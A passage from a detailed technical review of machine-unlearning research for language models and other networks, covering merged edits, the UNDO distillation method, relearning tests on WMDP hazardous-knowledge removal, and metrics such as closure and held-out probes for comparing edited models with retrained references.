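None of the studies by Kolbeinsson, Xu, Xiao and Rosati and their respective colleagues compared a combined edit with a model retrained by the original's procedure. The closest comparison is in Rosati and colleagues' results, which include one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models. At the highest learning rate, that model needed about 126 steps to pass 60%. At the next highest rate, it had not passed 60% after 510 steps, while the ELM model did so in 23. This suggests a large difference between filtering and ELM, but the two models have different designs and training data, so the filtered model can't serve as the reference for the ELM model.

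Tang and colleagues compared a merged edit, NegMerge, with a retrained reference, but they did so in image classifiers and only as a baseline for their own method. NegMerge fine-tunes several copies of a model on the forget set, rather than taking the task vector from a single copy. It keeps the changes that have the same direction across the copies and subtracts the result. This is a simple combined edit, since each copy could have supplied an edit by itself.

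They scored each method by how closely three accuracies matched the retrained model's: on the forgotten classes, on the training images of the other classes, and on test images. If $d_F$, $d_R$ and $d_T$ are the absolute differences, the score is

$$(1-d_F)(1-d_R)(1-d_T),$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. It penalises forgetting too much as well as too little. The results for removing ten classes of cats and dogs from a pretrained network fine-tuned on the TinyImageNet dataset were:

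| Model | Forgotten classes | Other classes | Test images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 100.0% | 74.5% | 1 |
| One vector subtracted | 0.3% | 89.7% | 62.6% | 0.789 |
| NegMerge | 0.9% | 91.6% | 64.3% | 0.816 |
| Best version of Tang and colleagues' method | 0.0% | 99.9% | 73.6% | 0.990 |

Merging brought the model slightly closer to the reference. On CIFAR-100, the gain was even smaller, from 0.858 to 0.860. In both cases, forgetting was already nearly complete, and most of the remaining distance was collateral damage. Tang and colleagues attribute this damage to overlap between the subtracted vector and directions that the other classes need. Copies fine-tuned on the same forget set will tend to share that overlap, so agreement among them does little to remove it. Their method penalises the overlap directly, and a single edit made this way closed most of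 the gap.

Matching three accuracies is also weak evidence that two models are alike, and forgetting a class of images is much simpler than losing a capability. For language models, Lee and colleagues do compare against a retrained model, but they study unlearning followed by distillation, which is a different kind of sequence. The *Deep Ignorance* models would make the missing comparison possible for the combinations described here. A researcher could apply MCU and CIR to the unfiltered model, separately and together, then run the same relearning test on the edited models and a filtered one. This would show whether adding the second technique brings the model closer to the filtered one or only lowers its score.

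## Unlearning, adding noise and distilling into a new model

Lee and colleagues compared edited language models with retrained references. They could pretrain both from scratch because the models were small, and they chose harmless capabilities to remove.

Before trying any practical method, they trained the original model to reproduce the reference model's outputs. A developer could rarely use this edit, because it requires the reference model to exist already. But it trains directly towards the right behaviour, which ordinary forget losses only approximate. If training on outputs could remove a capability, this edit was the most likely to do so.

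### Copying the reference's outputs

The experiment had a language version and an arithmetic version:

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each model | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Capability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Original model's training | 1 billion tokens of English, 1 billion of Korean | About 100 million tokens of sums in all four operations and English text |
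| Reference's training | 1 billion tokens of English | About 100 million tokens, with more English in place of multiplication and division |

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. At each position in a text, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the KL divergence between its probabilities and the teacher's. Here the teacher was the reference. The texts included the forget material, so the student learned to respond to Korean passages as a model never trained on Korean would.

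Lee and colleagues trained two students this way, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. In both cases the divergence fell almost to zero, so the students' outputs were nearly the same as the reference model's.

They then gave all three the same relearning test, 500 steps of fine-tuning on the forget material. For the language models, this was about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean in the original's training data. They repeated the test at ten learning rates and recorded each model's best score across those rates at each point in the fine-tuning. The student that started from the original's weights recovered the capability quickly, while the student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the reference. The order was the same at every learning rate.

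Both students had the same teacher, texts and loss, so the difference in relearning must come from their starting weights.

The earlier toy model, with a skill of $a\times b$, suggests why training on outputs leaves the stored knowledge in place. The original has $a=5$ and $b=1$, and the reference's skill is 0. Suppose that training lowers the squared difference between the two skills. The step on $b$ is then proportional to $a$ and the step on $a$ to $b$, so at first the switch, $b$, changes five times as fast as the knowledge, $a$. If the steps are small, $a^2-b^2$ stays at 24, so when $b$ reaches 0, $a$ is still $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9. The outputs now match, so the loss is zero and further training changes nothing. If a student starts with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.1$, the same training never increases $a$.

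Gradient ascent, NPO and similar edits also train on outputs, using a less accurate target than the reference. Improving their forget losses may therefore bring a model's answers closer to the reference's without removing any more of the capability. Lee and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence about edits that control which weights or internal directions may change, such as the combination Xiao and colleagues tested, because its matching step put no such limits on the original model.

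### Distilling an edited model into a new one

A developer who already had a retrained reference would not need to distil it, so Lee and colleagues instead distilled an edited copy of the original model. For the edits, they used gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy (MaxEnt). MaxEnt trains the model to give every possible token equal probability on forget text, while an ordinary loss preserves its performance on the retain set.

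MaxEnt took only 100 training steps on the language model and ten on the arithmetic model. It raised the language model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 and its loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.45, so the edited model predicted Korean text barely better than such guessing would. The arithmetic model's accuracy fell from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 87.5% to 79.5% on addition and subtraction.

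Each edited model then served as the teacher for a randomly initialised student of the same size and design. The student trained on the same mixture of unlabelled text as the original model, for the same number of steps. Every student relearned the removed capability more slowly than its teacher under the same test, and some relearned it at nearly the same speed as the reference.

The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic. The teacher edited with RMU still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division questions correctly, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%. Its student resisted relearning better than the teacher did, but clearly less well than the reference. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the first edit matters because a poorly edited teacher can pass on some of what it was supposed to forget.

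Even the best of these students matched the reference only in how hard it was to retrain. A student of the MaxEnt teacher learns to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary when given Korean text, whereas a model trained only on English would presumably give English words more probability. The student's outputs could therefore be quite different from the reference's despite the similar difficulty of retraining, which is the opposite of the first experiment's result.

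This version saves labelling, but it saves no training steps because the student goes through a full training run. The edit needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues compare this with filtering, which requires classifying every document.

### Adding noise instead of starting again

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the edited model instead of discarding it. They call the procedure UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

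1. Apply an ordinary edit that suppresses the capability, and keep the edited model as the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher, shrink all its weights and add random noise to them.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the teacher's outputs, until it has recovered the abilities that the developer wants to keep.

The second step uses the formula

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

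Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the teacher's weights, and $N$ is a fresh set of random weights like those that training normally starts from. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. When $\alpha=0$, the copy is identical to the teacher. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the copy is completely random and the procedure becomes the full distillation described above.

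With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.80 and a random value of −0.50 give a new weight of $0.4\times0.80+0.06\times(-0.50)=0.29$. Shrinking accounts for 0.48 of the change and noise for only 0.03, so most of the damage at this setting comes from shrinking, despite the procedure's name. Lee and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$ at each of four values of $\alpha$ and found that $\alpha$ largely determined both how well the model resisted relearning and how long it took to repair. Noise made some difference when $\alpha$ was only 0.1.

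In the toy model, the edit left $a$ at 4.9 and $b$ at 0. Shrinking with $\alpha=0.6$ lowers $a$ to about 2.0, and distillation should not raise it again because the teacher's skill is 0. Relearning would start at about 16% of its former speed, because the step on $b$ and the skill gained from that step are both proportional to $a$. In a real network, however, the hazardous ability shares weights with useful ones, so repairing the useful ones may restore part of the hazardous one.

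### What each amount of damage costs

Lee and colleagues tested eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, using the MaxEnt models as teachers and keeping $\beta$ at 0.1. Distillation stopped when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. They scored the result as

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{edit}}}{P_{\text{reference}}-P_{\text{edit}}},$$

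where each $P$ is a model's performance on the forgotten capability after the relearning test. A score of 0 means that noise and distillation added nothing to the edit, and a score of 1 means that the model resisted as well as the retrained reference. Suppose that relearning brings the edited model to 80% accuracy and the reference to 50%. An UNDO model that reaches 65% then scores 0.5.

More damage made the models more robust but took longer to repair. For the language models, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and even $\alpha=0.2$ slowed relearning noticeably. The arithmetic models needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. At $\alpha=0.6$, distillation used about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO at its strongest setting was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered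 data, while using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the data.

The saving in compute is probably smaller than it looks, because it was measured in training steps and a distillation step takes more computation than an ordinary one. The teacher has to process the text as well as the student. As a rule of thumb, running a model on some text takes about a third of the computation needed to train it on that text. If the teacher is as large as the student, as it was here, 60–80% of the computation for retraining becomes roughly 80–107%. The strongest setting may therefore save little or no computation compared with retraining, although it still needs fewer labels.

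Retraining has no equivalent to the intermediate settings because it can't be done halfway. With $\alpha=0.6$, UNDO kept its advantage over the edits that use less compute, and over other methods designed to resist relearning, after both 40 and 500 steps of fine-tuning.

### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used WMDP and Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They edited the model with MaxEnt or RMU, targeting either biology or cybersecurity, then applied UNDO.

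WMDP comes with collections of hazardous and harmless documents, but the two seem to differ in many ways besides their subject. Lee and colleagues suspect that an edit can reduce its loss by training the model to tell the collections apart, with little effect on the model's answers to the benchmark questions. Before the first edit, they had another language model turn both collections into questions and answers in the same format, which left the subject as the main difference.

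The distillation was much lighter than in the small experiments. They set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and $\beta$ to 0, which shrank each of the copy's weights to three-quarters of its value and added no noise. They had no access to Gemma's pretraining data, so they used 300 million tokens of web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations, equal to 0.015% of the 2 trillion tokens Gemma had trained on. Each run took about seven hours on one H200 processor.

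UNDO slowed relearning for both edits and both subjects. The tests used seven kinds of fine-tuning and reported the most successful one. But UNDO lowered general ability by an average of 4.88 points on MMLU, and this loss largely offsets its advantage over other methods. In biology, no other method was better on both MMLU and resistance to relearning, but several came close. In cybersecurity, UNDO was only competitive with the other methods.

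More damage was not an option with so little data for the repair:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so Gemma recovered none of its above-chance score at the setting that had worked well in the small models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of distillation data and expect that a large developer, with the original corpus and far more computation, would avoid the problem. This is plausible but would be expensive to confirm. If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining data as the small models did at $\alpha=0.6$, distillation would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many as Lee and colleagues used.

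The WMDP test therefore covers only a weak form of the method. It also has no retrained Gemma for comparison, so the results can show that UNDO slowed relearning but not how close it came to matching a retrained model.

### Is it worth the cost?

Critics of UNDO had hoped for a method that used far less compute, ideally about 1% of pretraining, and left a model nearly as hard to retrain as the reference. UNDO needs about 30% to get halfway to the reference's resistance to retraining. The researchers accept that this is a lot, but point out that developers previously had no option between an edit that takes little compute and a full retraining run. They also expect large developers to have faster ways of distilling than theirs. A run with little damage could serve as a low-compute trial before a full distillation, which even the sceptics found worthwhile.

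The strongest counterargument is that many developers already distil their models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Editing the large model first would add only the cost of the edit. This works well for a hazard that the developer discovers before the planned distillation, but it helps much less with one found in a finished product, because the developer would have to distil again and repeat the later training that made the model an assistant. Lee and colleagues also used students of the same size as their teachers, so their experiments don't show how well a smaller student would do.

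Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, has since become more pessimistic than many of his readers about removing capabilities with little compute. In his 2025 personal essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, he argues that a network doesn't store its capabilities in separable pieces. Training produces weights that are useful for prediction in general, and each capability depends on many of them. To remove a capability, a developer has to rebuild much of that structure, and the more there is to rebuild, the more compute it takes. An edit that changes the weights only slightly leaves the structure intact, and fine-tuning soon reconnects it. Lee suspects that no method can be robust and also use little compute in today's dense networks, and he writes that "the goal itself may be incoherent".

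He considers damage necessary but not sufficient for robust removal, since a developer must also restore the useful abilities and check that the hazardous one doesn't come back. He recommends using distillation when it is already planned, or designing models for removal from the start, as gradient routing and selective gradient masking do.

The experiments support part of this view. One very accurate way of editing outputs failed, and making UNDO more robust took more compute. But the experiments don't show that every low-compute method must fail, and Lee acknowledges that he has no formal argument for why fine-tuning should always find the old structure. Xiao and colleagues' later results are some evidence against the strong version of his claim. Without a new pretraining run, their combined edit stopped the model from regaining most of its lost accuracy. But they used a different relearning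 test and had no retrained model for comparison, so the two sets of results can't establish whether the strong version is true.

### Distillation compared with filtering

Another objection is that distilling an edited model may be a roundabout way of filtering data. An RMU model works roughly as if it had a built-in classifier, because it produces noise only when the text looks hazardous. A student distilled from it learns useful things only from harmless text, much as if the rest had been filtered out. The developer could instead train an ordinary classifier on a few labelled examples and use it to choose which tokens the student learns from.

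This weakens the claim about labels, because the comparison between 0.01% and 100% assumes that someone labels every document by hand, which real filters don't require. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on a set of labelled documents only about 0.05% as large as the set they had to screen. That is more than 0.01%, but far closer to it than to 100%. A fair test would give both methods the same small set of labels and compare the resulting models. Lee and colleagues compared UNDO only with a perfect filter, which sets a high standard for robustness but exaggerates how much labelling a filter needs.

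The researchers reply that a student learns from the teacher's predictions, which can reveal more than the text does. Suppose a company has two data centres, and the developer wants the student to learn the location of only one. A filter removes every sentence that gives the other location. Given a harmless sentence about the first data centre, an unedited teacher may still assign both locations a high probability, and the student then learns both. Editing the teacher can in principle stop this leak, because it changes the predictions. The researchers' trials suggest that the danger depends on the subject. Filtering the distillation text worked for Korean, which rarely appears in the same contexts as English, but not for a topic within children's stories.

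### Can the student inherit what the teacher hides?

The same sort of leak can survive an edit. An edited teacher may answer every test question wrongly and still assign slightly higher probabilities to the right answers, and a student trained on billions of these probabilities could recover some of the capability. The researchers saw this in another small experiment. They edited a model to remove its ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into a new student. The student relearned the ability easily, which they say would not have happened with filtered data.

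Hazardous biology is probably more like the tree stories than like Korean, because it shares most of its vocabulary and many of its ideas with biology that the developer wants to keep. Korean also made up half of the original model's training data, far more than any hazardous subject would. The clean separation in the main experiments therefore came from an easy case, and the developer of a real model would need a relearning test to find out whether the teacher had passed any of the hazardous capability to the new model.

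Lee's essay cites research on "subliminal learning", which found that a teacher can pass on traits through apparently unrelated text, but only to a student that started from the same initial weights. A randomly initialised student should therefore be safe from this. UNDO's student is a damaged copy of its teacher, though, so the protection presumably weakens as $\alpha$ falls. With the setting used on Gemma, the student kept 75% of every weight.

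Some critics also question whether the relearning test is long enough, since a determined attacker could train for more than 500 steps. The researchers consider it demanding by the standards of the field. They searched for the most effective learning rate, and in arithmetic even the retrained reference reached about 50% accuracy, so the test was long enough for a model to learn much of the skill from scratch. A longer test would bring all the models closer together, because any of them can learn multiplication with enough data. It would measure how much training an attacker needs more than what the weights still contain. Lee and colleagues did not test recovery through prompts or other methods that leave the weights unchanged.

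## Measuring how close an edited model is to the retrained one

Lee and colleagues judged their models mainly by how hard it was to teach them the removed capability again. An evaluator can also compare an edited model with the retrained reference without training either further. This takes less computation and can show whether the edited model has forgotten too much or too little. The result depends on which questions the evaluator asks, their exact wording, and how much two retrained models would differ from each other.

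### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

Three benchmarks recur in this research, but only two of them come with a retrained reference:

| Benchmark | Material to forget | How the model learned it | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 1%, 5% or 10% of a set of invented authors | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| MUSE | News articles or books | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Pretraining | No |

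TOFU scores an answer partly by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the stored answer's words that the model reproduces in the same order. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, object that this rewards wording more than knowledge. One stored answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that replaced "Historical Fiction" with "romance" would reproduce eight of the ten words and score 0.8, despite getting the genre wrong. The reply "historical novels" would score only 0.1. Tiwary and colleagues instead count the content words and numbers in the stored answer that don't already appear in the question.

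TOFU's reference model allows a more direct comparison. Bao and colleagues, for example, tested whether an edited model's answers differ from the reference's. They found no clear difference for their masked edit, but this doesn't prove that the two models are the same, because a test with few questions can miss a large difference.

MUSE also uses its retrained model to measure leakage, meaning whether an attacker can tell that the edited model was once trained on the forgotten text. The attack should give the same result on both models.

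WMDP is the only one of the three that tests hazardous knowledge, and its scores are the hardest to interpret. A low score counts as success, but the benchmark doesn't show how low a retrained model would score. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model that knows no biology could score anywhere from 25% to 46%, depending on how well it uses option length. An edit that lowers the score from 46% to 25% may have removed knowledge of biology, or it may only have stopped the model from using option length to choose answers.

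O'Brien and colleagues reduce this problem with two replacement tests. The robust subset consists of the 868 remaining multiple-choice questions, and the cloze test scores each answer separately. A stronger model might still find a clue in the robust subset's answer options. Neither test comes with a target score, but the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models' scores can serve as targets for edits of the matching unfiltered model.

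### Closure

When a reference exists, an evaluator can express an edit's progress towards it as a single number. Ye calls this number closure. If $\mathcal{L}_F$ is a model's loss on the forget set, the closure of an edited model $m$ is

$$\kappa(m)=\frac{\mathcal{L}_F(m)-\mathcal{L}_F(\text{original})}{\mathcal{L}_F(\text{reference})-\mathcal{L}_F(\text{original})}.$$

Closure is 0 if the loss hasn't changed and 1 if it equals the reference's. Suppose that the original has a loss of 0.40 and the reference a loss of 1.00:

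| Model | Loss on the forget set | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0 |
| Edit A | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| Edit B | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 1 |
| A and B combined, if their effects add up | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| Edit C | 1.90 | 2.5 |

Edits A and B each fall short of the retrained model's loss on the forgotten material, but combined they come close to it. Edit C has the highest loss on that material, but it overshoots the retrained model.

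Ye could measure closure properly because the models were small and took only 3 to 18 minutes each to retrain. They forecast how volatile each stock in the S&P 500 would be over the next five days. Ye built 3,200 pairs of original and reference models, then tried four edits for removing the crisis year 2020 from three kinds of forecasting model. Each edit had to work for four training periods, with 2020 at a different position in each.

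The best edit for all three kinds of model was the hinge penalty, which stops raising the forget loss at a preset threshold:

| Forecasting model | Closure across the four periods | Time compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TSMixer | 0.74 to 1.18 | 0.4 |
| Transformer | 1.12 to 1.36 | 0.4 |
| SegRNN | 0.44 to 0.79 | 0.2 |

Only the combination of TSMixer and the hinge penalty stayed near 1 throughout. Fine-tuning on the remaining data and SCRUB both usually moved the model too little. SCRUB trains a model to imitate the original on retained data and to depart from it on the forget set. The fourth edit, TS-Unlearn, pushes forecasts for the deleted year towards random noise. It closed at most a fifth of the gap at its preset strength and overshot at higher strengths. An edit's success on one kind of model didn't predict its success on another.

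Noise was also the wrong target, because one reference model that had never trained on 2020 still forecast that year well. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the outcomes, compared with 0.55 for the original model. Most of the original model's skill on 2020 therefore came from training on other years. As TS-Unlearn pushed the forecasts for 2020 towards noise, the correlation on a later test year fell from 0.49 to 0.42.

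Closure has weaknesses that matter for hazardous capabilities. It becomes meaningless when the original and the reference have nearly the same loss. If their losses were 1.00 and 1.01, an edited model with a loss of 1.03 would have a closure of 3, even though all three models are almost identical. Ye found closure unusable for the calmer years, which the models had hardly memorised. The gap also depends on which examples are excluded. When Ye excluded examples whose inputs included any of 2020, as well as those whose forecasts did, the average gap for the Transformer fell from 0.527 to 0.375.

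Closure is also based on average loss. If the reference has a loss of 1.0 on each of two facts and the edited model has losses of 0.2 and 1.8, closure is 1, even though the edited model still predicts the first fact much better than the reference does. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the models fact by fact.

### Trained wordings and held-out probes

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Sen Yang and Yuen-Hei Yeung compared edited language models with references one fact at a time. They started with nine open models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They taught each model four invented facts to forget later and four to keep, using three wordings of each fact and mixing in text from Wikipedia. To make the reference, they repeated the training without the four facts to forget. They used five random seeds for each model, which gave 45 pairs of original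 and reference that they call cells.

They then edited the original models in up to five ways, with four settings for each, and obtained 820 edited models. Three of the edits were loss-based:

- gradient ascent with a loss on the retained facts
- NPO with the same kind of retain loss
- KL reversion, which trains the model to match the starting model on the forget facts and the original on the retained ones.

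The other two changed the weights more directly. One subtracted a task vector, and the other learned a mask that sets selected weights to zero.

Such edits are commonly scored by their KL divergence from the reference model on wordings that appeared in training or in the edit. Yang and Yeung checked this score against held-out probes, which ask about the facts meant to be removed in wordings that never appeared in training or editing. Edited models that were adequate by the common score still retained these facts. Their loss on the probes was 2.82 nats lower than for facts they had never learned (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high.

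Between 77% and 87% of the models with loss-based edits showed residual knowledge on the held-out probes, because the edits had suppressed only the wordings used in their loss. The weight edits carried over to new wordings much better but damaged the retained facts. The two kinds of edit could therefore work well together if the loss-based edit can repair the retained facts without bringing the forgotten ones back. Yang and Yeung didn't test this, since each of their 820 models had only one kind of edit.

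Results on familiar wordings can be misleading, as KL reversion shows. On those wordings, models edited by KL reversion or task vectors were about 2 to 4 nats from the reference, while those edited by gradient ascent or NPO were 5 to 7 nats away. The paper concludes that methods that restore the earlier model come about twice as close to retraining as methods that suppress answers. But on the paper's held-out probes, KL reversion was among the edits that left the facts in place, so the ranking is weak evidence that KL reversion removes anything. The same caution applies to the paper's TOFU results, where KL reversion was 0.1 nats from the reference and the suppression methods were 0.7 to 1.2 nats away.

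### How much two retrained models differ

An edited model is close enough to the reference if it differs from it no more than a second retrained model would. To measure this variation, Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference three times in one cell from each model family and compared the rebuilt models on every held-out fact. They took the 90th percentile of the differences as the family's tolerance, which ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, with a median of 0.93. A distance of 2 nats from the reference would be within the tolerance for the Qwen models, which varied most, but more than twice the median family's tolerance. Three rebuilds are too few to estimate these tolerances precisely.

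Yang and Yeung had originally planned to use the same thresholds for every model. An edited model had to meet three requirements:

- It showed no detectable residual knowledge on held-out probes.
- Its loss on the retained facts had risen to no more than 0.5 nats.
- After relearning the forget set, it was within 0.5 nats of the original on other text.

Only 3 of the 820 edited models passed all three requirements, but this is not strong evidence against unlearning, because the retrained reference usually failed too. The reference passed the first requirement in 43 of the 45 cells, the second in 11, the third in 7, and all three in only one.

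The thresholds were too strict. Even the original model met the second requirement in only 4 cells, because it had never learned the retained facts well enough to reach a loss of 0.5. Its median loss on them was 1.20. The third requirement was also unrealistic, since further training on the forget set moved the original model more than 0.5 nats from where it started in 31 cells. A developer who sets a threshold for an edited model should first check that a retrained model can meet it.

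Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed thresholds with limits based on each cell's own models and each family's tolerance. Under these limits, 38 of the 820 edited models passed, in 15 of the 45 cells. Qwen models, which had the widest tolerance, accounted for 29 of the 38. When Yang and Yeung applied the strictest family's tolerance to every model, only 4 passed.

The mask passed most often, 16 times out of 100, while KL reversion never passed. But the mask worked only on certain model designs, including Qwen's, so some of its lead may come from Qwen's wide tolerance.

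The new standard also led to a different choice of edit. In the 15 cells where at least one model passed, the best model by the new standard was on average 0.80 nats from the reference on held-out probes, compared with 5.17 nats for the model that looked best on familiar wordings. The 0.80 is partly circular, as Yang and Yeung acknowledge, because the new standard selects for closeness on those probes. The 5.17 is more informative because the older selection method never used them.

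### How many questions a test needs

The test for residual knowledge compares invented facts that the edited model should have forgotten with similar ones that no model ever learned. For each fact, Yang and Yeung took the edited model's loss and subtracted the loss of the starting model, which had learned neither group. If the edited model has forgotten the first group, this change should be about the same for both. A smaller rise for the facts it should have forgotten means the model retains some information about them. Subtracting the starting model's loss corrects for some facts being harder to predict than others. Both groups are scored with the same edited model, so general damage that raises the loss on everything isn't mistaken for forgetting.

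The test puts all the facts in order of this change and asks whether the forget facts cluster at the low end. Suppose there are $m$ forget facts and $n$ probes about unlearned ones. If the two groups don't really differ, every ordering is equally likely, so the chance that all the forget facts come first is

$$p_{\min}=\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}.$$

No result can be stronger than this, however much the model remembers. An evaluator who tests $K$ edited models at once also has to allow for the greater chance of a false alarm. With the correction that Yang and Yeung used and an overall error rate of 5%, the test can't detect anything unless $p_{\min}\le 0.05/K$. They had 16 edited models in some cells and 20 in others, so the limits were 0.0031 and 0.0025. With four forget facts, the number of probes makes this much difference:

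| Probes | Possible orderings | Smallest p-value | Can the test detect anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 0.0143 | No |
| 7 | 330 | 0.0030 | Only with 16 models |
| 8 | 495 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 16 | 4,845 | 0.0002 | Yes |

All 820 edited models passed the test with four probes, but 498 of the same models failed with 16 probes. For 238 models, every forget fact fell below every probe, which is the most extreme result possible. A developer who used only four probes would have reported complete success.

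Adding probes is an easy remedy because it requires no extra training. Adding forget facts also helps, but it changes the training and therefore the models under study. The formula gives only a minimum, because a test that can detect extreme differences may still miss small ones, especially with just four forget facts. Of the 322 models that passed the 16-probe test, only 28% counted as equivalent to the never-learned level within a margin of 0.93 nats.

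### Deletions that a test can't detect

A test can include many questions and still measure the wrong thing. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, studied this by applying tests to retrained models instead of edited ones. A retrained model has never seen the deleted item, so a test that doesn't detect the deletion is at fault.

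They first trained 502 models on two sets of images, deleting one image at a time. For 7.8% of the images in one analysis, the deletion changed the model in a way that the test detected only when it included parts of the internal activations that the original output layer ignores.

A simpler experiment shows how this happens. Luo and colleagues trained a small network to produce 256 pairs of a colour and a shape, such as a red circle, with equal frequency. For each pair, they retrained the network without it, sampled 1,020 outputs, and tried to identify the missing pair. They identified all 256 deletions by counting pairs, but couldn't reliably identify any by counting colours and shapes separately in the same outputs. Removing the red circle lowers the share of red outputs from 6.25% to 5.88%, and removing the red square lowers it by the same amount.

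They also proved a limit on what a small set of measurements can distinguish. Suppose an evaluator has a separate score for each of $n$ possible deletions, and each score is a weighted sum of the same $d$ measurements. The evaluator wants every wrong deletion to produce at most a fraction $\rho$ of the score that the right one produces. This is possible only if

$$d\ge\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho^2}.$$

For 256 possible deletions and $\rho=0.1$, the evaluator needs at least 73 measurements. Counting 16 colours and 16 shapes separately gives only 30 independent measurements. With a single measurement, the formula gives $\rho \geq 1$, so a wrong deletion can score as high as the right one. An average score on WMDP is a single measurement, so it can show that an edited model has lost something, but not which parts of the hazardous knowledge are gone.

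Partial deletion causes a related error. Suppose an edit is supposed to remove two facts, but the evaluator's score depends only on the first. The score is high when both facts are gone and low when both remain, but it is just as high when only the first is gone. Luo and colleagues examined all 120 ways of deleting two items out of 16. They counted a score as suitable if every wrong deletion scored at most 25% of what the correct deletion scored. Suitable scores existed for all 120 when the wrong deletions considered left both items in place, but for none when they included deletions of just one of the two. For a hazardous capability, this suggests checking any test against a model that has lost only part of the forget set.

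Luo and colleagues also used the colours and shapes to test edits. An edit succeeded on a pair if the test detected that pair's removal at least 90% of the time and gave a false positive for any other removal at most 5% of the time. In the main comparison, retraining succeeded on all 256 pairs, and the best edit, a form of gradient difference, succeeded on 16.5%. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss succeeded on none. They almost eliminated the requested pair but distorted the others so badly that the test gave a positive result for everything.

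According to the paper's abstract, only retraining covers every deletion. That holds for the main comparison, in which most edits had 80 training steps. With 800 steps, five of the 28 edit configurations also succeeded on all 256 pairs, but they saved no training steps because retraining also took 800.

### Evaluating without a reference

A developer without a retrained model can still show that an edit has failed, because Yang and Yeung's test for residual knowledge doesn't require one. The test worked well on models whose history they knew. With a fresh set of wordings, the original model failed in all 45 cells and the retrained model passed in 44.

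But the test needs facts that can't be inferred from the retained data, and TOFU's invented authors follow patterns too regular for that. TOFU's reference model has a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on answers about these authors that it wasn't trained on, compared with about 8 on unrelated new questions. When 8 was used as the standard, all 16 edited models seemed to retain the forgotten authors and failed in each of three runs. If a developer kept editing a model until it passed, its loss on the forgotten answers would be far higher than the reference's.

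Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this result. Under certain assumptions, an evaluator without the reference can reliably choose the right edited model only if the available measurements determine how well the reference would do on the forgotten material. To check whether a set of facts is suitable, they propose giving the starting model the retained evidence that bears on each fact and measuring how well the model then predicts it. If the evidence makes a fact easy to predict, a retrained model could probably infer it too. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the original and the reference. The estimate could identify unsuitable facts, but it didn't help choose among edits for the suitable ones.

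The test is hard to apply to hazardous knowledge. Much of that knowledge may follow from general science that the developer wants to keep. The test also needs a starting model that lacks the knowledge, which the developer won't have if the capability came from pretraining. The test is better suited to arbitrary details that a model could have learned only from the forget set, but a good result on those details is weak evidence that the wider capability is gone.

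Tiwary and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the original instead, since the developer always has both. Their audit measures how much less likely each stored answer has become. The audit score is the probability that the likelihood of a random forget answer has fallen further than that of a random retained one, so 0.5 means no separation between the two groups and 1 means complete separation. They also tried three other ways of measuring the change and reported whichever worked best for each edit, which inflates the scores somewhat.

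A high audit score shows that the edit affected the intended material, but not that it brought the model closer to the retrained one. When Tiwary and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 10% of TOFU's authors from an 8-billion-parameter model, the audit score was 0.97, but the model's recall of the other authors had fallen to 0.02. The audit measured the difference between the model's decline on the removed authors and its decline on the others, so the score could be high even though the edit had severely damaged both.

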